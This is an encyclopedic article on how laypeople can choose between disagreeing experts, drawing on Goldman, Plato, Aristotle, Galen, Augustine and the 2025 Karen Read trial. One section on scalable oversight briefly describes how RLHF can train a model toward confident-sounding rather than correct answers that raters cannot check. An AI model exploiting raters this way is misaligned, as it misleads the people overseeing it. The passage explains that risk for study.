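# The novice–expert problem: how a layperson can choose between disagreeing experts

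## What is the novice–expert problem?

The novice–expert problem is the question of whether someone without expertise in a field can have good reasons to trust one expert over another when the two disagree. It belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses faces the problem, and so does a voter who hears economists disagree about a tax. Plato wondered how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender, but the present debate starts from *Experts* (2001), a paper by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman.

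In this debate, a novice is someone who has no opinions in the field, or none they trust enough to settle a dispute between its experts. A putative expert is someone who claims to have expertise, or who others believe has it, whether or not they do. A cue is any evidence about an expert that a novice can assess without having that expertise.

Court cases provide clear examples. In spring 2025, a jury in Dedham, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Karen Read had killed her boyfriend, the Boston police officer John O'Keefe, by reversing her Lexus into him and leaving him in the snow. Two crash reconstruction specialists disagreed about his injuries (Fox News, 2025). Judson Welcher, for the prosecution, testified that the injuries were "consistent with being struck by a Lexus" and with hitting a hard surface such as frozen ground. Daniel Wolfe, for the defence, had tried to recreate the collision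 with a crash-test dummy and found the injuries inconsistent with it, given the damage to the car and to O'Keefe's clothes.

Cross-examination revealed that Wolfe's dummy was much smaller than O'Keefe, that Wolfe had switched between types of dummy arm, and that he had run only one test at each speed. Another crash specialist could say whether a bigger dummy would have changed the result, but a juror may have no idea how much any of these facts matter.

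The jury acquitted Read of murder, manslaughter and leaving the scene, and convicted her only of driving under the influence, according to Michigan Public's *Karen Read's second murder trial ends with an acquittal* (2025). The verdict does not show which specialist the jurors believed, because the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and jurors who could not choose between Welcher and Wolfe had grounds to acquit. The law gives undecided jurors a default, which patients and voters seldom have.

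Lawyers have long worried about this problem, which Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, calls the "expert dilemma". Saks quotes its most famous statement, by the American jurist Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors were to decide between rival claims when each rested on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Courts call experts because jurors lack specialised knowledge, but without that knowledge jurors can't tell which expert is right. Hand thought that only a tribunal of people with the specialised experience could decide. That may be right, but it would replace the novices instead of helping them. Cross-examination and opposing experts still leave jurors to make the choice, and if the judge appoints another expert, jurors must decide whether to believe that expert too.

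### Goldman's question

Goldman asked whether novices, while remaining novices, can make justified judgments about which of two rival experts is more credible. They cannot simply study the subject, because Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability will stop them from becoming experts before the decision is due. A lucky guess would not count as justified. The novice need not accept either expert's view outright, but must find a reason to give one more credence than the other.

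One place to look for an answer is the philosophy of testimony, which studies when we should believe what other people tell us. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whose views Goldman discusses, both hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept whatever someone presents as true, provided it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. This entitlement does not depend on any experience of how honest or well informed speakers tend to be. Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we have no special information about their reliability. Such views are attractive because hardly anyone has checked enough testimony at first hand to establish that people are generally reliable, so without some default trust, many ordinary beliefs would lack justification.

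Learning more about a speaker can strengthen or destroy a hearer's default reason to believe them. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while a stranger nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. You have reason to believe the descriptions, but you lose it when you open your eyes and see that the stranger is wearing a blindfold.

When two experts contradict each other, the default supports both equally, even though the hearer knows they cannot both be right. A juror who hears Welcher say there was a collision and Wolfe deny it still has no reason to favor either. This is consistent with Burge's principle, which has an "unless" clause, since a contrary expert is surely a reason for doubt. Supposing that speakers pass on their justification along with their claims doesn't help either, because a novice cannot tell which expert has it. The novice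 therefore has to choose using what they can find out about each expert or about other people's opinions.

### Is reliance on experts blind?

The philosopher John Hardwig doubted that a novice could find out much. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition *p*. B has not carried out the inquiry behind *p* and lacks the competence to do so. B cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society came to know more than any one person could check. On this view, when experts have an opinion on a matter, a rational layperson usually defers to them instead of making up their own mind.

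That advice applies when there is only one expert or the experts agree. When experts disagree, Hardwig grants that the layperson has no method for deciding between them, and must either suspend belief or reach one on "some admittedly nonrational basis". But he adds in a footnote that a layperson who can somehow rank the experts may defer to the best of them, though the best may disagree too. In a 1991 paper Hardwig went further, calling the layperson's trust "at least partially blind" and later simply "blind". Goldman read this as a form of scepticism, in which the layperson might gain knowledge from an expert but have no rational justification for having trusted that expert.

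Goldman replies by distinguishing two sets of reasons. The novice lacks the expert's own reasons for the conclusion (R), but may have reasons (R*) to think that one expert has better reasons than the other. For example, a juror who learns that an expert witness lied about having a degree has some R* but no R.

Hardwig's 1985 position seems to give him no reason to object to this in principle. The formula already credits B with reasons that concern A and not *p*. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to refuse deference when they find that an expert is biased or lying, and to ask other experts who is any good. He and Goldman disagree about how much such reasons can help a layperson. Hardwig thought that a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks, that confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge, and that consulting more doctors merely extends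 the layperson's dependence on experts. Goldman thinks that R* can sometimes distinguish between two serious contenders. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) rejects this view on the ground that novices lack the expertise needed to use the cues well.

### Experts who judge other experts

Goldman distinguishes the novice's problem from the expert/expert problem, which scientists face all the time when they judge one another. He draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who calls this process calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with the scientist's own opinions. A rival crash specialist, for example, could go through Wolfe's tests, disagree about the dummy and think less of Wolfe as a result. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies on the opinions of other researchers whom they have already calibrated directly. Both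 methods start from the scientist's own opinions within the field, which a novice does not have.

This also makes an expert's motives matter more to a layperson than to a peer. Hardwig observes that bias does less damage among peers because they can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits. A layperson mostly has to accept or reject the arguments without testing them, and so has more reason to ask who is paying the expert.

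However, scientists can be novices too, even within their own field, and a physicist is a novice about a good deal of physics. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their own team had reached a given number in it. All of them were experimentalists and could not have made the theoretical revisions that their results might call for.

Goldman compares the novice's own position to that of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no prior view of who did it, but can learn from others whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees. These checks bear on each witness's opportunity and ability to know what happened, and they require no knowledge of the crime itself. Goldman spends the rest of the paper investigating whether comparable checks exist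 for people who claim special knowledge rather than presence at the scene.

### What a novice can check

An expert's argument usually includes some statements that a novice can check, which Goldman calls exoteric. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. At the Read trial, the claim that the damage to the taillight did not fit the alleged collision was esoteric for the jurors. The claim that the dummy was smaller than O'Keefe was exoteric, since anyone with both sets of measurements could confirm it.

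Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't understand. Others, like the one about the taillight, are easy to understand, but the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Even with access to every fact, the novice may be unable to judge how strongly the facts support the conclusion, which is the juror's problem with the small dummy.

A statement can also move from one category to the other, because whether it is esoteric depends on who is judging it and when. Goldman's example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 this was esoteric for ordinary people, who could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner cannot say which repair will fix it, but can tell afterwards whether it runs.

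Goldman then lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two putative experts, without claiming that there are no others:

1. The novice can attend to the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's.
2. The novice can find out whether other putative experts agree with one side or the other.
3. The novice can consult appraisals by meta-experts, people whose judgment of who is an expert is itself reliable, including the appraisals that lie behind degrees and other formal credentials.
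4. The novice can look for interests and biases that might distort what each expert says on the question.
5. The novice can examine each expert's track record of right and wrong answers in the past.

### Judging an AI system that knows more

People who rate the answers of a superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms the people judging it, are novices in this sense. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A rater who knows the subject well is like one expert judging another. Once the model knows more than the rater, the rater's own opinions no longer settle whether an answer is right, and a rater shown two conflicting answers is in much the same position as the Read jurors. Yet developers can go on using the feedback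 only if it stays accurate, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out. Methods by which weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems are called scalable oversight. The judges may be people or, as in Engels (2025), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, weaker AI systems. Researchers can simulate the problem by choosing questions that specialists can answer and ordinary participants cannot, then marking the participants' answers against the specialists'. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, did this with people who could chat with an unreliable model, and these people did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. That is encouraging, but the design needs specialists who know the answers. For tasks on which a system beats the combined efforts of humanity,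 *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) found no existing approach entirely satisfactory.

A model trained with RLHF poses a further difficulty because it learns partly from the judgments of people like those who will later have to judge it. Welcher and Wolfe, by contrast, learned their trade before the Read jury existed. If raters reward confident explanations more reliably than correct ones, training will produce confident explanations, and confidence will no longer help a layperson tell who is right. Courts face a milder version of this problem. Saks notes that when one expert does not see the case as a lawyer would like, the lawyer may find another who does, and can then subtly influence that expert's views. But the lawyer has to work with existing experts, while RLHF changes the adviser itself over a great many ratings.

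## How did ancient writers pose the problem?

Goldman traced the problem to Plato's early dialogues, especially the *Charmides*, where Socrates raises it about doctors. The scholar Scott LaBarge had pointed him to these dialogues. Translators often render the Greek word at issue, *technē*, as "knowledge", but Goldman, citing LaBarge and Jyl Gentzler, suggests that "expertise" may be closer.

### Only a doctor can test a doctor

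Socrates reaches the problem while trying to define temperance with Critias, an Athenian aristocrat. Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. If this let people recognise who knows what, it would be extremely useful. They would attempt nothing they did not understand, they would hand each task to someone who did, and a state run this way would make no mistakes. Socrates replies that such a science could not pick out even one doctor. In Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

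1. Medicine differs from other sciences by its subject, which is health and disease.
2. Anyone testing a person's claim to know medicine must therefore examine what that person says and does about health and disease, and nothing outside it.
3. The tester must find out whether the words are true and the actions right.
4. Nobody can find that out without knowing medicine.
5. Therefore only a doctor can distinguish a doctor from an impostor.

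Socrates extends the conclusion to every craft: practitioners can recognise their fellows, and nobody else can.

Plato's argument depends mainly on the claim that the tester may look only at what the person says and does about health. Plato derives this from the fact that medicine is about health, but the subject of a skill does not limit what can be evidence that someone has it. A stranger who grew up in Athens probably speaks Greek, and you can find out where the stranger grew up without knowing any Greek. A patient who asks where a doctor trained is looking for much the same kind of evidence. So laypeople could have evidence of a doctor's skill even if they cannot assess a single prescription. In Goldman's terms, Plato shows that the layperson lacks the doctor's own reasons (R), but not that the layperson lacks reasons to trust the doctor (R*).

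The claim that nobody without medical knowledge can judge a doctor's words and actions is also too strong. It is plausible while the patient is still ill, but a family without medical training can later see whether the patient has died.

One defence of Plato is that Socrates and Goldman set different standards. Critias wanted a science, so Socrates asks who could identify doctors as reliably as an expert could. Goldman's novice needs only a good reason to favour one expert over another. A layperson might often judge doctors sensibly, on decent evidence, and still fall well short of the reliability Critias needed to run a state without error.

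The conclusion that only doctors can test doctors is awkward for Socrates, who tests generals and orators while denying that he has any expertise. The political theorist Melissa Lane explains in *Experts in Politics* (2024) that Socrates looks for self-contradiction. If he shows that someone's account of their own subject conflicts with other things they accept, and they cannot defend it, they are probably not an expert. Spotting a contradiction takes logic and patience but no medical knowledge, so this method is an exception to the rule.

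But the method works much better for exposing frauds than for finding experts, because a quack with a consistent theory would pass and a good surgeon who had never tried to define health might fail. It falls under the first of Goldman's five sources, the arguments that experts give.

### Teachers and past works

The *Laches* is the Platonic dialogue closest to Goldman's two-expert case. Two fathers, Lysimachus and Melesias, want to know whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. They consult two generals. Nicias favours the training, but Laches thinks it worthless. Lysimachus then asks Socrates to cast the deciding vote.

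Socrates refuses to settle the matter by majority vote. He asks Melesias whether, in choosing exercises for a son's coming contest, he would follow the majority or the one person who had trained under a good master. Melesias chooses the trained person, and Socrates agrees that knowledge should decide the question. He proposes asking each adviser who his teachers were. When Laches objects that some people become skilled without teachers, Socrates accepts this but says that such people should have to show more than one piece of work they have done well.

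These two requests anticipate Goldman's third source of evidence (credentials and the appraisals behind them) and his fifth (track records). But the argument in the *Charmides* could undermine both. Socrates wants teachers who were good themselves, and the fathers would have to know that they were. The skill in question is the care of young men's souls, so the evidence of an adviser's track record would be people who have become good under the adviser's guidance. Fathers who cannot tell which education makes a son good may not be much better at recognising a good son.

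Laches has an easier case against the teachers of armoured fighting. He says that none of them has ever distinguished himself in war. He once saw one of them, Stesilaus, go into a sea battle with a scythe fixed to a spear. It caught in the rigging of a passing ship, and Stesilaus ran along the deck holding on to it until he had to let go, while the other crew laughed. A layperson could see that this had gone badly. But it is only one incident, and by Socrates' standard Laches should produce several.

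Laches also observes that these teachers never perform in Sparta, where people care about war more than anything else, and that they prefer audiences who would admit to being poor soldiers. He is appealing to other experts, since fathers who cannot judge armoured fighting themselves can still notice that its teachers avoid the people who can.

Lane, adapting LaBarge, finds four of Goldman's sources of evidence in Socrates: arguments, consensus, credentials and track record. Socrates also considers whether experts can teach their expertise, which Goldman does not, but he doesn't share Goldman's interest in bias. Lane notes that Socrates sometimes insists that only other experts can apply these criteria, which is the main objection to laypeople relying on them.

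### The orator and the doctor

In the *Gorgias*, Plato attacks the idea that novices can solve the problem by listening to two speakers and choosing the more convincing one. Socrates' opponent, the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias, boasts that an orator would beat a doctor if they competed before an assembly for the post of city physician. He says that he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept drugs or surgery they had refused when the doctor recommended them.

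In Plato's *Gorgias*, translated by Lamb in 1925, Socrates gets Gorgias to admit that an orator can out-persuade a doctor only in front of a crowd, and that "the crowd" here means the ignorant. The orator would not succeed in front of other doctors. So a speaker who does not know medicine can be more convincing than one who does, provided that the listeners don't know any either. An orator therefore doesn't need to know the facts and needs only a technique for seeming to know them.

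Socrates earlier distinguishes persuasion that teaches from persuasion that only produces belief. He points out that no speaker could teach a large jury about such important matters in a short time, and Goldman's novices are just as short of time.

This is a direct objection to relying on the experts' arguments. But it rests on Gorgias's boast, and Socrates draws his conclusion only on the assumption that orators really are more convincing than doctors. Gorgias's best evidence is also a little odd, because at the bedside he was arguing for the treatment the doctor had prescribed. The patients did well to listen to him if the doctor was right, but he would presumably have persuaded them just as easily if the doctor had been wrong.

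Gorgias says that orators, like boxers, should not use their skill against just anyone. That rule would at most restrain a dishonest orator. An honest orator who was mistaken about medicine would still be more persuasive than the doctor.

### Aristotle and the people who live in the house

Aristotle takes up a political form of the *Charmides* argument. It seems that only doctors should judge a doctor's work, and that geometers should choose a geometer and steersmen a steersman. He asks why ordinary citizens should then elect officials and hold them to account, as they do in democracies.

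In the *Politics* (translated by William Ellis as *A Treatise on Government*), Aristotle uses "doctor" broadly, to cover three groups: people who make up medicines, people who prescribe them, and people who understand the science but never practise it. He thinks we trust the judgment of the last group as much as that of practitioners. Lane compares them to a gymnastics judge who never reached the level of the gymnasts. This is a good point against Plato's claim that the tester must be a doctor, but it doesn't help a novice, because these judges have studied medicine.

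The more radical reply, which Aristotle gives in *Politics*, is that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. He says that the head of a household judges a house better than its builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. The householder knows nothing about building but does know whether the rooms are cold. Aristotle thus denies that judging work requires the knowledge needed to produce it. He also anticipates Goldman's fifth source, track records, since a builder's record consists largely of houses that people have lived in.

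The householder can judge only what shows up in use, and may live above bad foundations for years without noticing. The judgment also comes after the house is finished, so it helps the next customer more than this one. The steersman is hardly a novice, since he is an expert in steering, though not in carpentry. Medicine is even harder to judge. Patients can tell that they feel better, but they have much weaker evidence that the treatment was responsible, since many people recover without any.

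Aristotle claims only that the argument holds for some arts, and his examples do not include patients judging doctors. To apply it to politics, he needs government to be more like a house than a course of medical treatment. Plato's comparisons of government with medicine and navigation assume the opposite. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* reports the philosopher Renford Bambrough's objection that these comparisons beg the question, because they assume that experts can settle political questions as they settle questions in those crafts.

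Aristotle also suggests that people who individually judge worse than the experts may judge better, or at least no worse, as a group. This resembles Goldman's second source, agreement, but Goldman has the novice count other putative experts, while Aristotle counts citizens.

Elsewhere in the *Politics*, Aristotle hints at the source that Lane could not find in Socrates. Discussing whether laws or men should rule, he says that patients who suspect their enemies have bribed the doctor to kill them would rather treat themselves from a book. He adds that doctors who fall ill call in other doctors, because their feelings might distort their judgment of their own case. The patient's suspicion concerns money and enemies, not health and disease, so it is the kind of evidence that Socrates' argument leaves out.

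### Galen's advice to patients

Galen, a Greek doctor who became famous in Rome in the second century CE, wrote a practical guide to the problem, *On examinations by which the best physicians are recognized*. It survives in Arabic, and Albert Iskandar edited and translated it into English in 1988.

According to Explore Galen's *How to Choose a Doctor*, part of a website on Galen's life and work, anyone could practise medicine in Rome and there was no standard accreditation. In a small town, people soon heard whether a healer was any good, but in Rome a dangerous charlatan could stay anonymous. Galen wrote for educated readers without medical training, and told them that a good doctor follows Hippocrates and is skilled at prognosis, or predicting the course of an illness.

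Whether a doctor follows Hippocrates is a poor test for a layperson. Any doctor could claim to, and checking the claim would require knowing what Hippocrates taught and whether the treatment agreed with it. Prognosis is a much better test. A patient cannot assess the reasoning behind a prediction that the fever will return in two days, but can tell in two days whether it has returned. As with Goldman's eclipse, an esoteric prediction becomes exoteric when it comes due. This is the strongest ancient answer to the claim that only a doctor can judge what a doctor says, and it anticipates the use of track records (a later section covers how well laypeople can check them today).

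Galen's most famous success shows the test applied to rival experts. His friend Eudemus, a philosopher, had another attack of fever after taking a drug that other doctors had prescribed, and Galen suspected the drug. According to Explore Galen, Galen examined Eudemus's urine the next morning and predicted a further attack, which came. The other doctors gave up hope and ridiculed him. Galen then predicted the timing and remission of three attacks and said that Eudemus would recover, which he did. A series of specific predictions, made while rivals expected the opposite, is far more impressive than a single remark that the patient will get well. However, the story comes from Galen himself, who had a strong motive to remember his successes.

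Another of Galen's stories reveals a weakness in the test. In a passage in Explore Galen's *Learn About the Images*, he enters a sick man's house with an acquaintance called Glaucon and passes someone carrying a pan of thin, bloody fluid out of the bedroom. Galen recognises the fluid as a definite sign of liver disease, but he goes in as though he has seen nothing and takes the patient's pulse.

An onlooker who had not seen the pan would have credited Galen with an astonishing sense of touch. The onlooker would have been wrong about his method but right that he knew medicine, since a layperson who saw the fluid would not have known what it meant. A fraud could make the same impression by bribing a servant to describe the patient's symptoms. Hippocratic writers had already recommended prognosis as a way to win patients' trust, so doctors had a motive to practise impressing patients as well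 as treating them.

Prognosis also measures only part of what a patient wants, because a doctor may be excellent at predicting deaths but no better than anyone else at preventing them.

### Augustine's fool

Augustine gives the most pessimistic ancient version of the problem in *De utilitate credendi* ("On the Usefulness of Believing"), written in about 391 to his friend Honoratus. Honoratus was a Manichaean, part of a religious movement that promised to teach by reason alone and criticised the Church for demanding belief first. Augustine replies that foolish people would do best to follow the wise, but asks how they can find them when many people claim wisdom and contradict one another. He says that people can recognise gold without owning any but cannot recognise wisdom while they lack it, so a fool who is shown signs of wisdom will not know what they are signs of.

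Augustine's problem is harder to answer than the one in the *Charmides*. A person ignorant of medicine still knows what it is to be well, and can judge a doctor's results by that. Augustine's fool is ignorant about how to live, so he may see nothing worth having in a wise person's life. Aristotle's householder and Galen's patient both rely on a standard of success that they had before they met the expert, and the fool has no such standard.

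Augustine concludes that in religion only God can remove the difficulty, by giving fools an authority they can recognise partly by its miracles and partly by its many followers. Miracles work somewhat like Galen's predictions, since anyone present can see them, but Honoratus would have had to take most of them on other people's word. The appeal to the number of followers looks like Goldman's second source, but by Augustine's own argument most of those followers could not have recognised wisdom either.

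## What makes someone an expert: being right or being recognised?

Augustine's difficulty would vanish if having many followers made a person wise. Few people would accept that about wisdom, but some scholars hold a similar view about expertise. They think an expert is someone whom enough people regard as an expert. Goldman thinks instead that an expert must know a great deal, whether or not anyone notices. A novice comparing two experts needs to know whether to look for recognition or knowledge.

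### Experts as people who know the truth

Goldman is concerned with people whose expertise lies in knowledge, not with violinists or billiards players. He calls his definition "veritistic", meaning that it depends on truth. It has three parts:

1. The expert has more true beliefs about the field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people.
2. The expert has a substantial body of true beliefs by an absolute standard, and not only in comparison with other people.
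3. The expert has the skills to find true answers to new questions in the field, if necessary by using instruments or databases.

Goldman includes the absolute standard because avoiding a few common mistakes doesn't make someone an expert in a field where nearly everyone is badly wrong. He admits that the threshold is vague. *Expertise* (Goldman, 2016) gives the example of an astronomer who has just discovered a planet and has only three true beliefs about it. Nobody else has any, but three are hardly enough to make the astronomer an expert on the planet.

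False beliefs complicate the definition. Suppose an oncologist has 1,000 beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, 100 of them false, while a herbalist refuses to form any opinion about it. The herbalist has fewer false beliefs, but nobody should ask the herbalist about the drug. The 2001 threshold excludes the herbalist, who has no true beliefs about the drug either. In 2016, however, Goldman required experts to have both more true beliefs and fewer false ones, which would exclude the oncologist. He suggests in a footnote that a high ratio of true to false beliefs might be enough. The herbalist example comes from the philosopher Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, which would drop the requirement about false beliefs altogether.

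Goldman also distinguishes primary questions, which are the ones researchers in a field most want to answer, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, from secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers think of them. A strong expert knows a great deal about both, but Goldman also accepts a weak sense of "expert" for people who know only the secondary questions well. If two scholars have read everything and disagree about nearly all the primary questions, both are weak experts but at most one can be a strong expert. A novice who learns that both know the literature therefore still doesn't know which of them to believe.

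Some people have plenty of true beliefs without being experts in any ordinary sense. Croce imagines a ski instructor, Denny, who memorises the answers to 10,000 physiology questions to help his brother cheat in an exam. Croce concludes that experts need to understand how the parts of their field fit together. But Goldman's 2001 definition already excludes Denny, because he could not answer any question beyond those 10,000.

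Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, describes a harder case. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, instantly answers anything Max asks. Max can therefore find true answers to new questions, and if Goldman's expert may use a database, it is hard to see why Max may not consult Andrew. Grundmann therefore requires experts to have more evidence than most people, reason from it better, and thereby reach sufficiently reliable judgments. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, similarly requires that experts can form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert, so a coffee connoisseur, for example, has to taste the coffee. Both proposals exclude Max, although a novice who only wanted the right answer could reasonably ask him.

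### Experts as people with a reputation

Goldman defines a reputational expert as someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not that belief is true. He considers this only the appearance of expertise, but on a reputational definition, being an expert requires nothing more. In the 1990s Neil Agnew, Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes proposed that the minimum requirement for being an expert is that some reasonably large group considers you one. Goldman quotes the philosopher Matt Stichter, who replies "Only if we say you are" to anyone who loudly claims to be an expert.

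The view that an expert is simply someone recognised as one has some support. Nobody can count another person's true beliefs without relying on human opinion. When a court or a newspaper needs an expert, it finds someone whom other people recognise, and perhaps the word "expert" just names that social role. Critics influenced by Michel Foucault and Jürgen Habermas go further and argue that what experts present as neutral fact is merely what people have agreed to count as fact.

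Goldman concedes that we may not find out who was right until centuries after their deaths. He thinks experts are therefore hard to identify, but that this does not change what makes someone an expert. He replies to the critics that if the supposed facts are really ideology, the people promoting them were never experts. He also argues that when we call people experts without thinking they know anything, we are sometimes adopting someone else's point of view. For example, someone who doesn't believe in past lives can still say that their aunt consulted an expert on past lives.

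A further problem is circularity. If being an expert just means that people believe you are one, it is unclear what they believe about you. Grundmann avoids the circle by supposing that experts are reputed to have better judgment in the field than most people. But the public can be wrong about whose judgment is better, so the definition relies on a fact about expertise that does not depend on reputation.

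The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give a social account of expertise that doesn't depend on reputation. They count people as experts if they have mastered a field's language and methods, which people learn by spending time with its practitioners (discussed further in the section on credentials).

### Experts as people who do something useful

In his 2016 paper, Goldman moves some way towards the social accounts. He defines an expert as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in a field that they could not manage alone. Reputation is still irrelevant, because a good doctor has this capacity even when she has just arrived in a town where nobody knows her, and a fraud with many patients lacks it. Goldman still thinks experts can help because they have true beliefs.

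Croce argues that this definition excludes some experts and includes people who are not experts. He imagines a chemist, Shyler, who cannot explain anything to a layperson but is surely an expert, since she makes important discoveries. A grandmother who has a vague idea of how fish breathe can help a grandson who has none, but she is not an expert on fish.

Croce therefore defines experts by their capacity to contribute to progress in their field. That capacity requires a better understanding of the field than most people have, along with traits such as curiosity, creativity and perseverance. On this definition, the people who know most may be poor advisers, and Croce would rather they did research than taught badly.

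His definition seems too narrow. Fileva points out that a person may understand a subject well enough to teach it at university but lack the will or creativity to add to it. Grundmann mentions experts on wine, who have no science to advance, and a scholar who can still think clearly after a stroke but can no longer speak or write. The definition may also be too broad, because mathematicians have helped advance biology without being experts in it.

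### Three difficult cases

Three historical figures show how the definitions differ. Franz Gall, a phrenologist, believed that the shape of the skull reveals personality. Ptolemy, an ancient astronomer, thought that the Sun went round the Earth. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, was doing remarkable work before any institution recognised him.

| Definition | Gall, on phrenology | Ptolemy, in his own time | Ramanujan, before recognition |
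|---|---|---|---|
| Veritistic | Only in the weak sense | Yes, if he knew enough truths | Yes |
| Reputational | Yes, among believers in phrenology | Yes | No |
| Helping laypeople | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contributing to research | No | Yes | Yes, if he understood his results |

Gall is the clearest case against the reputational definition. Grundmann says Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality from a skull. A phrenologist might still know every book on the subject and what every leading phrenologist thought. That knowledge is weak expertise, and it wouldn't help an employer judge whether a job applicant was honest.

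Ptolemy is a harder case for the veritistic definition. Goldman allows experts to be compared with people of their own period, so the best physician of the eighth century can count as an expert despite having more false medical beliefs than an average physician today. But the threshold is meant to be absolute. Grundmann thinks that Ptolemy passes it and Gall does not, presumably because Ptolemy could predict roughly where the planets would appear, though he was wrong about why. If a field got almost everything wrong, the definition implies that it had no experts, however careful its scholars were. Fileva accepts something like this about Democritus, who may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries without being an expert on what matter is made of.

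The philosopher David Coady would drop the threshold and count as an expert anyone significantly better informed than most of their community. This matters less to the novice than it might seem, because Goldman asks which of two people is more credible, and one can be more credible than the other even if neither is an expert.

On the reputational definition, Ramanujan became an expert only when other people noticed him, although being noticed did not improve his mathematics. Grundmann also uses Ramanujan against Croce, arguing that he was an expert without understanding because he often had correct results without proofs. But if Ramanujan had no proofs, it is not obvious what evidence he was reasoning from, so he is a difficult case for Grundmann too.

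### Does an expert need the public's trust?

Two articles in a 2025 issue of *Diametros* debate a more moderate social view. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (first published online in 2023), Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that nobody can be an expert on matters affecting the public unless the public trusts them as one. Their main example is from September 2021, when the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccines for healthy 12- to 15-year-olds, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were recommending them for the same age group.

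Giubilini and colleagues object that the veritistic definition lets us identify experts only if we already know the truth. Human beings may never know it, and laypeople are especially unlikely to. If they did, they would hardly need experts. In practice, we trust experts before we find out whether they are right.

These are good reasons to think that novices cannot apply the veritistic definition directly, but they do not show that it is false. Someone can be an expert even if no novice can tell, just as a banknote can be a forgery even if nobody in town can tell.

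Watson (2025) points out in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that Giubilini and colleagues worry about a lack of trust in public health experts, yet on their account people without the public's trust would not be experts. They would also have to say how many people must trust an expert, and whether creationists and Darwinists both have authority if the public trusts them equally. Watson therefore reads them more charitably, as saying that experts have authority when laypeople see reasons to trust them.

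He rejects this version too. Experts need to trust one another, because none of them can check all the work they build on, but the public's approval has no bearing on what people ought to believe. In Greek myth, the prophet Cassandra was right even though nobody believed her. Someone reading old manuscripts might find the defenders of miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air, more humble and honest than the defenders of germ theory, but that would not be a reason to believe in miasma.

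Watson seems to be right about what people should believe, while Giubilini and colleagues are right that experts whom nobody trusts will not get many children vaccinated. But in 2021, a parent who trusted both the British committee and the CDC had conflicting recommendations and could not have used trust to choose between them. Giubilini and colleagues say they are not trying to settle whom to believe in such cases.

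### What the choice means for a novice

If experts are defined by their reputation, a novice can identify them by asking around. When one of two rivals is much better known, that person is the greater expert by this definition, but the novice has no particular reason to think their answer is true. A patient with two diagnoses, for example, would still not know which disease to treat.

On a veritistic definition, reputation is only evidence of expertise, and its strength depends on how people formed their opinions. This makes the novice's task much harder. Fileva says that laypeople mostly cannot tell whether someone has the beliefs, understanding and independence that expertise requires, so they do best to look at training, professional employment and recognition by other experts. A supporter of the reputational definition might look at the same things. But if someone obtained a post through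 bribery, Fileva can say that it misled the public about the person's expertise, whereas on the reputational definition the person really is an expert until people find out.

### Can an AI system be an expert?

Goldman's definition refers to beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any. Yet in 2016 Goldman asked what Google was "if not an expert, or at least a 'meta-expert'". Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than their users to provide the truth. If a definition of authority excludes these systems because they lack beliefs, Lange takes that as a reason to reject the definition. If Goldman's test required true answers instead of true beliefs, a system that answers new questions better than specialists do would pass it.

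Lange distinguishes authority, which is relative to a particular person, from expertise, which requires passing an absolute threshold. On this view, a system could be an authority for a novice without being an expert. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) likewise defend comparing AI with human experts, but claim the comparison shows only that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They add that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

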